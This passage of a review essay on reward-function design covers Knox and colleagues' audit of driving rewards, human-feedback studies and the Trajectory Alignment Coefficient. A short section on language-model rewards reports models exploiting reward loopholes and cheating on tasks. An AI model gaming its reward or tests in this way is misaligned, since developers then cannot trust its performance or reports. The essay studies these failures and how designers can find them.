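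| 7. Trial and error | Changes to the reward function made to improve the agent's performance | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | A paper that leaves out part of the task definition | 9 of 10 papers |

### Crashing or staying parked

In his lecture, Knox calls the second check the most powerful method he knows. The designer picks two trajectories that everyone would rank the same way and adds up the rewards for each. In his example, a car gets +1 for progress on each of four steps and then -1 for crashing, for a return of 3. A car that stays parked gets 0 at every step, so its return is lower than that of the car that crashes.

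Each of these rewards looks reasonable by itself. Progress is rewarded, standing still is neutral, and crashing has the lowest reward of the three. The mistake appears only when the rewards are added up, as with P25's function.

The audit compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never moves. Nine of the ten functions allow this comparison; in the tenth task, collisions appear to be impossible. The returns below come from the paper's appendix, and the last column follows from the paper's formulas. Each function has its own scale, so returns are comparable only within a row.

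| Task | Return for crashing halfway | Return for staying parked | Penalty for the crash | Driving needed to earn the penalty back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town streets, the CARLA simulator's own example | 501 | 0 | 2 | 2 metres |
| Town streets, learning partly by imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 1,100 | 1.8 seconds |
| Town streets, with a motion planner | 175 | -3,711 | 50 | 6.7 seconds |
| Town streets, with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
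| Roundabout | 602 | -50 | 11 | 0.2 seconds |
| Highway | 674 | 0 | 10 | 0.3 seconds |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | None | None |
| Left turn at an intersection | -10.1 | -1 | 10 | Driving earns nothing |
| Driving through a crowd | -2,342 | -120 | 2,326 | Driving earns nothing |

Seven of the nine functions give the crash the higher return. Knox and colleagues add that the racing game should not be judged by real-world safety standards, and excluding it leaves six of eight. For the crowd task, their appendix prints a crash return of -515.71, but the formula beside it gives about -2,342. Their later results for this function depend on the crash return.

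The seven functions that fail reward the car throughout the drive, mostly for speed or distance. The two that pass penalize the car for time spent and for crashing, and one of them also rewards arrival. The car can't build up a surplus under these two functions to offset the penalty for a crash.

In the CARLA example, each metre of progress earns 1 point. The auditors describe damage as running from 0 to 1, with a weight of 0.00002, so wrecking the car cancels the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Nearly all of the 2-point penalty in the table is for ending up in the other lane.

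These functions have the same fault as P25's. Small rewards for a pleasant situation add up to more than the reward for the outcome that matters. We can't tell from the audit whether their designers made the mistake in the same way, because Knox and colleagues examined finished functions and corresponded with the authors but did not watch anyone choose the numbers.

### How much risk is acceptable?

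A reward function may still reward reckless driving even if it ranks a guaranteed crash below staying parked. In another of Knox's examples, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns -50. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing then has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

If q is the chance of a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

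10(1 - q) - 50q = 0

so q = 1/6. An agent that maximises this return will set off whenever its chance of crashing is below one in six. To lower that threshold to one in 1,000, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 50 to 9,990.

The audit applies the same reasoning to the published functions. The indifference point, p, is the probability of success at which the expected return from driving equals the return from staying parked:

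p = (G_parked - G_crash) / (G_success - G_crash)

Here G is the return of each trajectory. At this point, the car completes p/(1 - p) successful trips for every crash, and it also covers half a trip before the crash itself. Therefore

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 - p) + 0.5) × trip length

For the left turn, a successful drive has a return of 0.8, so p is 0.835. For the crowd, a successful drive has a return of -31.42, and p is 0.962. The trips are about 20 and 40 metres long.

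| Driver or reward function | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|
| The seven functions that failed the previous check | No minimum, since even a certain crash halfway beats staying parked |
| Left turn at an intersection | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd | 1.02 |
| Drunk US driver aged 16 or 17 | Roughly 2,000 |
| US driver aged 16 or 17 | Roughly 75,000 |

Knox and colleagues show the human drivers on a chart but don't give their numbers. They write that a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable under the crowd function. They also write that they assumed drinking multiplies the risk by 37. The last two rows are derived from these statements. US drivers aged 50 to 60 have the fewest collisions per kilometre of any age group.

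The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reward functions. The human figures include only collisions reported to the police and average over all kinds of driving, including long stretches of quiet road, while the two tasks cover only a few dangerous metres. But the risks per trip are unacceptable even without the comparison. Under these functions, setting off earns more reward on average than staying parked even if the car crashes in one of every six left turns, or in one of every 26 trips through a crowd of pedestrians.

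### Do the verdicts depend on the assumptions?

Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds, trip lengths and time limits for several tasks. They expect that other assumptions would not change the overall results. This is mostly right, but some individual verdicts are less certain than others.

The audit adds up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers train their agents with a discount factor below 1. Recalculating the returns with each paper's own discount factor leaves all nine verdicts unchanged. Discounting doesn't help these functions much, because the crash comes at the end of the drive, so its penalty is discounted more than the rewards before it. With ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 30 seconds away counts for 5% of its full penalty.

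The rules for ending a run matter more. In the task with traffic lights, a parked car earns 0.25 points per step, because standing still reduces its speed score without bringing it to zero. The paper's rules end a run when the car stops for no reason. The auditors assume this happens after ten seconds, which gives the parked car a return of 25. Without that rule, and without discounting, a car that stayed parked for more than four minutes would earn more than one that drove and then crashed. With the paper's discount factor, however, even an endless wait is worth only 25, compared with about 100 for the drive that ends in a crash.

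The two functions that passed also depend on a time limit to do so. The left-turn function subtracts 0.05 points for each second of waiting, and the auditors used a limit of 20 seconds. If the car could wait for more than about 200 seconds, crashing would have a higher undiscounted return than waiting. In the crowd task, the wait would have to last about 39 minutes. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same danger for a car stuck behind an obstacle. If waiting is penalized, the car may eventually get a higher return by driving into the obstacle.

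The conclusion about the motion-planner function is the least certain. The parked car's return of -3,711 includes a penalty of about 6,000 for not matching a desired speed of 60 km/h, but the agent sets the desired speed itself. If it lowers that speed almost to zero before parking, its return rises to about 2,290, well above the 175 for crashing.

That would reverse the verdict but reveal another fault, since a successful drive returns only about 550. The function gives up to 7.5 points per second for keeping away from other cars, and a car parked on an empty street can collect them until time runs out. This resembles the reward for staying at the water in Hungry Thirsty. The designers presumably wanted to discourage close passes, but they rewarded distance from other cars at every moment, even when there were none to avoid.

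### What a failed check means

A reward function can fail the crash-or-idle check without making crashing the optimal policy. All seven failing functions give a successful drive at least twice the return of a crash, so an agent that can drive safely would usually get a higher return by arriving. Some of these functions might pass the test Booth and colleagues used, which considers only the optimal policy. The audit's 7 failures out of 9 are therefore not comparable with the 16 out of 30 participants whose functions failed to encode Hungry Thirsty.

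The fault matters when the car cannot safely complete the drive, for example in thick fog or when the agent still drives badly. A person would stay parked, but these functions reward setting off anyway. The check also covers only one pair of trajectories, so a function can pass it and still misrank many other pairs. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient later extended the idea to many pairs.

### Why designers keep the penalty low

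A low crash penalty can be useful during training. Suppose that a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and a beginner crashes half the time. Driving is better than staying parked only if the crash penalty is below 10. With the penalty of 9,990 from the earlier calculation, the beginner should stay parked, but then it will get no practice.

A designer who works by trial and error and finds that the car won't move may lower the penalty until it moves. This would explain the small penalties in the table, although the audit doesn't trace how each designer chose them. All eight teams that described their process started with a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms until the agent drove well enough. They include the teams that wrote the two functions that passed the crash-or-idle check, so trial and error doesn't always produce a function that fails it.

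Trial and error probably has some benefits too. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in these papers' reward functions, and they suspect that the designers noticed and removed them during tuning. But a designer can only remove problems that appear in training. If the agent never has to choose between a dangerous drive and staying parked, the designer won't see that the rewards favour the wrong choice.

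Knox and colleagues suggest giving the agent a better starting policy, so that it can drive reasonably well before it is trained with the full penalty. Alternatively, the designer can define the true penalty first, train with a smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the agent improves. The smaller penalty is then temporary shaping, and the final reward function describes the real task.

Large penalties can also cause a technical problem. Some training setups clip rewards, limiting each one to a fixed range, often -1 to 1. Knox gives the example of a function that assigns -1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. After clipping to between -1 and 1, the collision penalty would be only as large as the reward for arriving.

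### Shaping without a label

Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping and that four did not, and they consider the other two debatable. The designers rewarded cars for passing other vehicles and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or having the turn signal on.

Most of these habits are usually signs of good driving, but a good driver sometimes has to break them. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

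Designers can limit this risk by keeping the shaping separate from the true reward, but the auditors found no such separation in any of the eight shaped functions they examined in full. None of the eight papers discussed whether the shaping changed the optimal policy. Two acknowledged using shaping, and only the racing paper discussed its drawbacks. The reward fell as the cars moved away from the centre of the track, so they tried to stay there and did not take the best line. The auditors count this as the one learned loophole they found.

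Only three of the eight papers reported the agents' returns. For the other five, readers can't easily tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from rewards that made collisions worthwhile.

Among the nine functions in the crash-or-idle check, all seven that failed included shaping, and the two that passed did not. If shaping were unrelated to passing, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 36 times. But most of the shaping terms the auditors list, such as lane-keeping, have little effect on the comparison. In most of the seven functions, rewards for speed or distance outweigh the crash. Designers who add hints about good driving may also tend to reward speed. The sample is small, and the auditors acknowledge that deciding what counts as shaping is subjective.

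### Later driving papers

Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed a larger group of driving papers and found similar problems, although the two groups overlap. Most of the functions simply added up their terms, and nine used weights that the designers had tuned by hand. Nine left out passenger comfort. Many gave a collision the same penalty whether the car gently bumped another vehicle or hit a pedestrian at high speed.

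In a simple sum, the size of each term acts as a weight. The crowd function is an unweighted sum, but its collision penalty is more than 20,000 times its penalty for one time step. So Abouelazm and colleagues are not quite right to object that a simple sum gives safety and progress the same weight. Someone still has to check that the sizes make sense together.

The review also points out that several progress rewards depend only on speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn them while driving away from its destination. The bicycle agent that rode in circles exploited a similar flaw more than 20 years earlier.

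Abouelazm and colleagues consider the eight sanity checks hard to apply because, they argue, nobody can verify by hand that a reward function never encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. This is a fair objection to using the checks to prove a function safe, but finding a fault can be much easier. The crash-or-idle comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic and would have exposed faults in seven of these functions before anyone trained an agent.

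Correcting the functions would be harder. Knox and colleagues tried to write a reward for progress, and the obvious measure was the fraction of the route completed. But this gives the same average score to a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second. They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. For deaths, a designer could use the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million in 2020. They don't offer a finished reward function for driving.

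### Rewards for training language models

Developers also write reward functions to train language models, especially for programming, where they can run a model's code and test it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on such rewards. Many of the systems combine several signals, such as test results, similarity to a reference solution and another model's judgement of quality. Developers often add these signals together with fixed weights, and Masud and colleagues warn that a high score on a secondary measure can then make up for failed tests.

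Suppose passing the tests earns 1 point and similarity to the reference solution earns up to 2. A broken program that closely resembles the reference might score 1.8, while a working program written in a different style scores 1.4. A designer could find this error with the kind of comparison Knox and colleagues used for driving. One remedy in the survey is to give the secondary reward, here the similarity points, only when the program passes its tests.

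Myopic ordering is less of a risk when the model gets a single reward for a finished answer, since there are no separate rewards to add up. It can recur when designers reward intermediate steps, as some of the surveyed systems do to give the model more frequent feedback.

Evidence on whether stronger models make faulty rewards more dangerous is mixed. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments on four training games with deliberate loopholes, where more capable models were better at finding shortcuts to high rewards. But *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A model that cheats less may still have learned from a faulty reward function, so this result is weak evidence of how well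 developers write reward functions.

None of these sources report observations of people writing rewards for language models. The survey by Masud and colleagues covers published methods, but not how their designers arrived at them. Researchers would have to observe language model developers at work to learn whether they rank outcomes and tune by trial and error as the Hungry Thirsty participants did.

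## Do people without training make the same mistakes?

Most of the 30 people in the Hungry Thirsty study ranked states by how good each one was, although all of them had been trained in reinforcement learning, where agents maximise a sum of rewards. Their training may have encouraged this habit, because reinforcement learning courses spend a lot of time on the value of states. Or people in general may think about rewards this way, in which case training just fails to remove the habit. Several studies of people with little or no training are relevant to this question.

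### Rewarding an agent while it learns

Some agents learn without a written reward function. A person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. The agent learns to predict this feedback and uses the predictions as its rewards. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) investigated how much such an agent should discount future rewards.

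The researchers expected trouble because trainers tend to be generous. In two earlier experiments, one on Tetris and one on getting a car up a hill, 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers were generous even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

Generosity causes problems when a task ends at a goal, because the agent may earn more reward by looping than by finishing, as with the pacing agent on the three-by-three grid. Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit. Trainers could press a key several times to send a stronger signal. But if a circuit earns 0.5 per step on average and the discount factor is 0.99, they would need more than 50 presses at the goal to make finishing worthwhile, and with a discount factor of 1, no number of presses would be enough.

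To test this, they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to teach a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze. The shortest route took 19 steps. They randomly gave each trainer an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent updated its plan about 40 times per step, so the plan was close to optimal for the feedback received so far. Training stopped after the agent reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

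Agents did worse as the discount factor rose. Those with a discount factor of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than those at 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 trainers in the analysis, 35 (83%) created at least one positive circuit, as did half of those who punished more than they rewarded.

Heavy discounting helps because an agent with a discount factor of 0 takes the action it predicts the trainer will reward most. It treats feedback as a judgement of each move, which is apparently what many trainers intend.

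Knox and Stone also found a way to avoid heavy discounting. In a second experiment, with 107 trainers, reaching the water sent the agent back to the start instead of ending its rewards. Agents then did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Those trained at 0.99 also seemed to learn more about the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful agents trained at 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values.

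This fix worked much less well when the agent updated its plans mainly for nearby states, as many algorithms for large tasks do. Knox and Stone therefore recommended heavy discounting for practical applications at the time.

### Rewards as messages

People may create these circuits because they don't expect the learner to add up its rewards. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, proposed that people use feedback to tell a learner whether an action was right. A learner that understands feedback this way considers every policy π the teacher might have in mind and estimates how likely each one is:

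P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

Here f₁ is the feedback for taking action a₁ in state s₁, and so on. Praise for an action makes the policies that include it more likely. Repeated praise only makes the learner more certain, so it has no reason to repeat a loop of actions to collect more praise.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea on a three-by-three grid. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and should walk two tiles up and two tiles right to a house, staying out of a garden that covers the four tiles at the bottom right. In the first experiment, 39 online participants saw 24 dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. They rated each move on a scale from an electric shock (-1) to a few treats (+1).

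Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every correct move and -1 for every wrong one. The direct route to the house earns 4. But the dog can also take three correct steps along the path, two wrong steps down through the garden, and one correct step out of the garden, back to where it started. Each lap earns 4 - 2 = 2, and the dog can repeat it forever. The participants' actual feedback for this lap totaled 1.2 on average.

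The researchers also asked participants whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of feedback, such as two scoldings and two praises, to no feedback at all. They used these answers to judge the loops that involved punishment. By this measure, 36 of the 39 participants created at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would want to repeat.

Most people gave feedback in one of two patterns. Fifteen rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 judged each move by the kind of tile the dog stepped onto, so they rewarded it for stepping onto the path even when it was walking away from the house. A dog could exploit this by pacing up and down the path. This second pattern closely resembles P25's ranking of states. It usually didn't come from misunderstanding the task, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned the house when they described what the dog should learn.

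Seeing a learner fail did little to change people's feedback. In three further experiments, each with 180 participants, people taught a virtual dog or child over ten rounds. Some learners interpreted feedback as messages, and others maximised its sum. Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path, but had much less success getting the maximisers to enter the house. A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival and punished mistakes succeeded with every type of learner, but participants didn't reduce the rewards for steps along the way when teaching a maximiser.

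Ho and colleagues' result is better evidence on whether people adapt than Knox and Stone's, because Ho and colleagues compared feedback for the same correct steps. Knox and Stone's trainers gave a smaller share of positive feedback when the discount factor was higher, and one complained that only the punishment key worked. These trainers may have been adapting to the discount factor, but an agent that keeps wandering off makes more wrong moves, so a trainer who judges each move separately will also punish it more.

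People became less generous once a learner had mastered the task. In an experiment where the dog improved regardless of the feedback, the rewards for correct steps fell but didn't disappear. After seven perfect rounds, the six-step lap earned 0.19 on average, which was not significantly different from zero.

Calling this feedback a mistake is a little unfair, because the participants thought of themselves as teaching a dog or a child, and either might well take praise as a message. People seem to think about punishment similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that sends a message at no cost to the recipient to work as well as one that imposes a cost. This kind of feedback causes problems when people give it to an algorithm that adds it up.

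### Goals and reward functions

In both of these studies, people reacted to behaviour as they saw it, whereas designers write a reward function in advance. The study by Rani and colleagues comes closer to that task. They asked 15 people recruited online to watch videos of a robot or a self-driving car and write objectives that would reproduce the behaviour. Each person did this for three tasks: moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and driving a passenger in a car that also had to recharge.

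For each task, participants wrote a goal and a reward function. The goal was a list of facts that had to be true at the end. The reward function was a table showing how many points the robot got for taking each action while each fact was true. For example, a participant could give 50 points for ending the task while the robot was holding the suitcase. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions.

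Five of the 15 people in the sample had taken an AI course, and one claimed expert knowledge of AI. The paper doesn't report whether these people did better than the others.

Rani and colleagues define an objective as correct if the behaviour in the video is optimal for it. A correct objective can still have one of two faults:

- It is underspecified if some other behaviour would be optimal too.
- It is overspecified if only the intended behaviour is optimal but a smaller objective would have achieved the same. The size of a goal is the number of facts in it, and the size of a reward function is the number of non-zero entries in the table.

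The definition of correctness is lenient. A table full of zeros would be correct but underspecified, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

Another 15 people did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a given goal or reward function. Two follow-ups to the writing task had 5 and 15 participants.

| Task | Responses of each kind | Goals correct | Reward functions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
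| Writing objectives, main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Writing objectives, with videos that showed when facts stopped being true | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Writing objectives, with points for facts alone (suitcase task only) | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Choosing the matching video | 45 | 93% | 91% |

In the main study, people's goals often included facts from the middle of the video because they were describing the steps rather than the result. They might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot had put it down by the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. In follow-ups where the videos showed which facts had stopped being true, goals did about as well as reward functions. Rani and colleagues conclude that people are equally capable with both, but this fits the follow-ups better than the main study, where reward functions did much better.

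Of the 21 correct reward functions in the main study, 16 were overspecified, four were underspecified and one was neither. People more often put in too much, although Rani and colleagues had expected them to leave out too much.

Participants still preferred goals. In the main study, 87% found goals easier to write and 73% found them more intuitive. Reward functions took 1.8 times as long to write, and participants rated the mental demand of writing them at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. They rated their performance at 14.2 with goals and 10.2 with reward functions. If higher scores mean better performance, as the other results suggest, participants felt more successful writing goals even though they got goals wrong more often.

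### Why this doesn't contradict the experts' results

Rani and colleagues write that non-experts are "not as bad at specifying reward functions as is generally assumed". But the robot tasks were easier in several ways than Hungry Thirsty, where 16 of 30 experts' reward functions failed to encode the task, so non-experts might not do as well as experts on Hungry Thirsty.

Participants only had to reproduce one run they had just watched, from one starting point, and every action had a predictable result. The experts had no example to copy, and their functions had to work in 12 layouts in which thirst returned at random. The interface for the robot tasks also let people reward ending the task. Someone who gave points only for ending it in the right state would have written a sparse reward function.

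Rani and colleagues also say that the agents in their tasks couldn't get stuck in loops. Suppose someone gives a robot 5 points for every step it holds a suitcase and 10 for delivering it. The robot earns 15 points if it has to deliver the suitcase after one step, but it can earn 1,000 without delivering anything if it is able to hold on for 200 steps. The same error that ruined P25's function could therefore have gone unnoticed in the robot tasks.

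Choosing the matching video was also easier because participants had three options, so a random guess would have been right a third of the time. The practitioner who told Muslimani and colleagues that it was very hard to guess behaviour from a reward function had no options to choose from.

One follow-up seems relevant to Hungry Thirsty because it asked people to give points only for facts, much as the experts had to reward states. Rani and colleagues infer that this is harder than rewarding actions, because reward functions no longer did better than goals. But 67% of the follow-up's reward functions were correct, compared with 47% in the main study, and the follow-up used only one of the three tasks. This is therefore weak evidence that the experts would have done better if they could have rewarded actions.

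### Wrong beliefs about the environment

People can also give misleading feedback because they misunderstand how the environment works. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in a randomised trial with 211 participants, mostly undergraduates (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, 2026). About 71% had little or no familiarity with AI or reinforcement learning.

Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie on a map full of holes. The map showed either grass or ice. The researchers then told half the participants that the ground was stable and half that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip. They gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. They never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't learn from the result.

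The warning moved people's feedback towards the best routes for slippery ground by about one standard deviation, on both grass and ice. The shift was similar for all three kinds of feedback. Statistically, participants' ratings of the risk accounted for 0.59 of the shift on grass and 0.33 on ice. These figures are less certain than the total shift, because the researchers randomised what people were told but not what they believed.

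A system that learns rewards from such feedback may misinterpret it. For example, if people avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is slippery, the system could infer that they prefer a longer walk.

Nobody in this trial wrote a reward function, and the trial didn't test whether people add up rewards, but a hand-written function can contain the same kind of error. Shaheen and colleagues calculated their routes with a reward of -1 per step, 10 for the cookie and -100 for falling into a hole. These rewards are for outcomes, so they describe the task however slippery the ground is. A designer who also rewards good routes needs to know how slippery it is. Suppose they believe it is slippery and subtract 33 for each tile beside a hole, because their model gives a one in three chance of slipping into the hole from there. If the ground is actually firm, an agent that doesn't discount future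 rewards will take up to 33 extra steps to avoid a single harmless tile.

### Does training cause the error?

Training is unlikely to be the main cause of these mistakes, because untrained people make them too. Most participants in Ho and colleagues' first experiment, and in Knox and Stone's maze experiment, created loops that an agent could exploit. People seem to naturally judge each move or place by how good it is, which works well with a learner that understands the judgement. Ho and colleagues say such loops are common even among people who understand reinforcement learning, though they base this on examples from earlier work rather than a test of experts.

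The experts may have been doing something similar. Someone who gives a state 0.3 because it is "fairly good" is choosing a number that would make sense as a message. But participants in the think-aloud study weren't asked whether they meant their numbers this way. Another possible explanation is that they knew the agent would add up the rewards but found the sum too hard to estimate, as P23's case suggests.

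We can't tell from the failure rates whether training helps, because no published study seems to have given experts and novices the same task. Researchers could give both groups Hungry Thirsty and remind a random half of each group that the agent will add up its rewards over all 200 steps. If the reminder helped novices but not experts, the experts' remaining errors would probably come more from the arithmetic than from misunderstanding what rewards are.

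## Which aids have helped experts write better reward functions?

If experts go wrong because the sums are hard to do in their heads, a tool that does the sums should help. Some researchers have built tools that do this and show designers how their function ranks whole trajectories. Others assume the written function will be flawed and use it as a clue to what the designer meant.

### Scoring a function by its rankings

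Knox's crash-or-idle check compares one pair of trajectories. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues extended the idea to as many pairs as someone is willing to judge. A domain expert, who knows the task but perhaps not reinforcement learning, ranks some trajectories. A program ranks the same ones by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

σ = (P - Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

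This is the same τ_b that Booth and colleagues used to compare learning contexts, and it ranges from -1 to 1. P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the expert's.

In Knox's example of the risky drive, the returns are 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash. Most people would rather stay parked than accept a 10% chance of crashing, but this function ranks the risky drive higher. Its ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs, so the score is (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67.

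The score depends on the return for a crash as follows:

| Return for a crash | Expected return of the risky drive | Pairs in agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.3 | 4 of 6 | 0.33 |
| -50 | 4 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |
| -90 | 0 | 5 of 6, and one tie | 0.91 |
| -100 | -1 | 6 of 6 | 1 |

A function that ranks a guaranteed crash above staying parked still gets a positive score, so a positive score doesn't mean the function is safe. The score also doesn't measure the size of an error. Lowering the return for a crash from -50 to -89 almost fixes the function but leaves the score at 0.67.

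In an endless task, potential-based shaping doesn't change the score if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states, because it lowers both returns by the same amount. If they start in different states, shaping can reverse which one has the higher return. For example, suppose one trajectory has a return of 5 and starts in a state with a potential of 4, while another has a return of 3 and starts in a state with a potential of 0. After shaping, their returns are 1 and 3.

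In a run that stops after 200 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, about 13% of the final state's potential remains in the return, so shaping could still reverse the ranking of a pair with close returns.

### Choosing between two functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners who had done reinforcement learning research. Each saw 12 recorded runs of Hungry Thirsty, ranked by a supposed domain expert, and then chose between two reward functions in each of four rounds. They did this under three conditions: with the functions alone, with each function's score, and with the scores plus a chart comparing the two rankings. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better on the task metric than agents trained on the other.

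| | Functions alone | With the score | With the score and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 11.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

The differences in correct choices and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, and three others chose correctly every time.

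In all 12 pairs listed in the paper's supplement, the better function gave a lower reward for being hungry but not thirsty, the state P23 had warned against rewarding. A practitioner who knew this rule could have made every choice correctly without the score, so the practitioners' 65% accuracy is surprisingly low.

The score can reveal a problem that a check of the optimal policy misses, as it can for [-0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], one of the worse functions. By the calculation used for P25, the best policy is to make trips for food even when the food is nine steps away, which earns 0.28 per step against 0.20 for staying at the water. Yet agents trained on this function averaged only 1.6 hunger-free steps out of 200. Without discounting, a run spent entirely at the water returns 40, while a run in which the agent has 29 hunger-free steps and is otherwise hungry and thirsty returns about 20. An agent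 that is still learning is therefore drawn to the water, and a score that includes poor runs can reveal this.

The result is better evidence about the score than about participants' understanding, because they could pick the function with the higher score. Most participants said the aids improved their understanding, but nobody tested whether they could then write a better function without the aids.

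The researchers also generated the supposed expert's ranking from the task metric, so it was unrealistically free of mistakes. They took all 12 runs from a layout with food and water in neighbouring corners, because the score ignores shaping only when the starting states match. Muslimani and colleagues warn that runs from a limited part of the environment may not reveal errors elsewhere. Many of the functions that failed in Booth and colleagues' study failed only when food and water were far apart.

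### Tuning eight weights

In their 2026 Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score also helps people tune a function themselves. The 11 participants had to match the preferences of an expert who wanted the spacecraft to touch down on the landing pad. Six participants, chosen at random, saw the score after each change to the eight weights, and the other five saw only the returns.

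The researchers then trained agents on each final function and recorded 125 landing attempts. Agents trained on functions from the six who had the score landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. Average workload was 2.8 with the score and 4.1 without it.

The averages hide large differences between people:

| Score of the final function | Did the participant see scores? | Landings on the pad |
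|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 0% |

Four of the five people without the score wrote functions that never got the spacecraft onto the pad. If one of them had written a good function, the group's average would have doubled to about 40%. The difference between the groups is significant (p = 0.042) only in a one-sided test, which checks for improvement but not harm. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The group with the score rated their own experience of reward design at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for the group without it. That difference wasn't significant, but with so few participants, experience could still have helped.

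In this sample, low scores predicted failure. All three functions that scored below 0.5 failed completely, and the lowest-scoring one gave the spacecraft 20 points for crashing. Moderate scores were much less informative, since functions scoring 0.61 and 0.62 had opposite results.

The function that scored 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. The score doesn't show whether its low success rate came from a failure to learn from a sparse reward, from describing the wrong task, or both. The second explanation is possible because the safe-landing reward, as described to participants, doesn't mention the pad.

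The score did little to reduce the work. Both groups averaged more than 40 adjustments, although one participant with the score needed only five to write a function that trained an agent to land every time.

### The price of preferences

Someone has to judge trajectories before a program can calculate any score, and neither study counted the time this takes. For Lunar Lander, one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better landing in each.

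Once those judgements exist, it is reasonable to ask why a person should still tune the weights. Muslimani and colleagues used the same 148 judgements to set the weights automatically. The original score is awkward for this, because it stays constant until some pair changes order and then jumps. They replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

average of y × tanh(α(G₁ - G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories in a pair. The label y is 1 if the expert preferred the first trajectory and -1 if the second. The tanh function rises smoothly from -1 to 1. A larger α makes the rise steeper, which brings the formula closer to the original score when there are no ties.

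Agents trained with the learned weights landed on the pad 70% of the time. That was not significantly different from the 63% for people who had the score, but it was significantly better than the 20% for people who didn't. Agents trained with the environment's standard reward function landed on the pad 100% of the time.

This weakens the case for using the score to tune reward functions by hand, at least when the features are fixed and the preferences are available. A person may still know something that the recorded pairs don't show, such as a danger that never came up. They can also use a few judgements to check a function they have already written, which needs much less data than learning one. In Hungry Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues compared scores based on 12 runs with scores based on 1,200. The two sets ranked 54 reward functions similarly, with an average Kendall correlation of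 0.83. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 runs.

Better tools may also make preferences quicker to collect. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experienced users had 21 minutes with each of two tools. Agents trained on the resulting preferences earned an average reward of 1,043 when users could compare groups of behaviours, and 648 when they compared one pair at a time. The sample was too small for the researchers to claim statistical significance.

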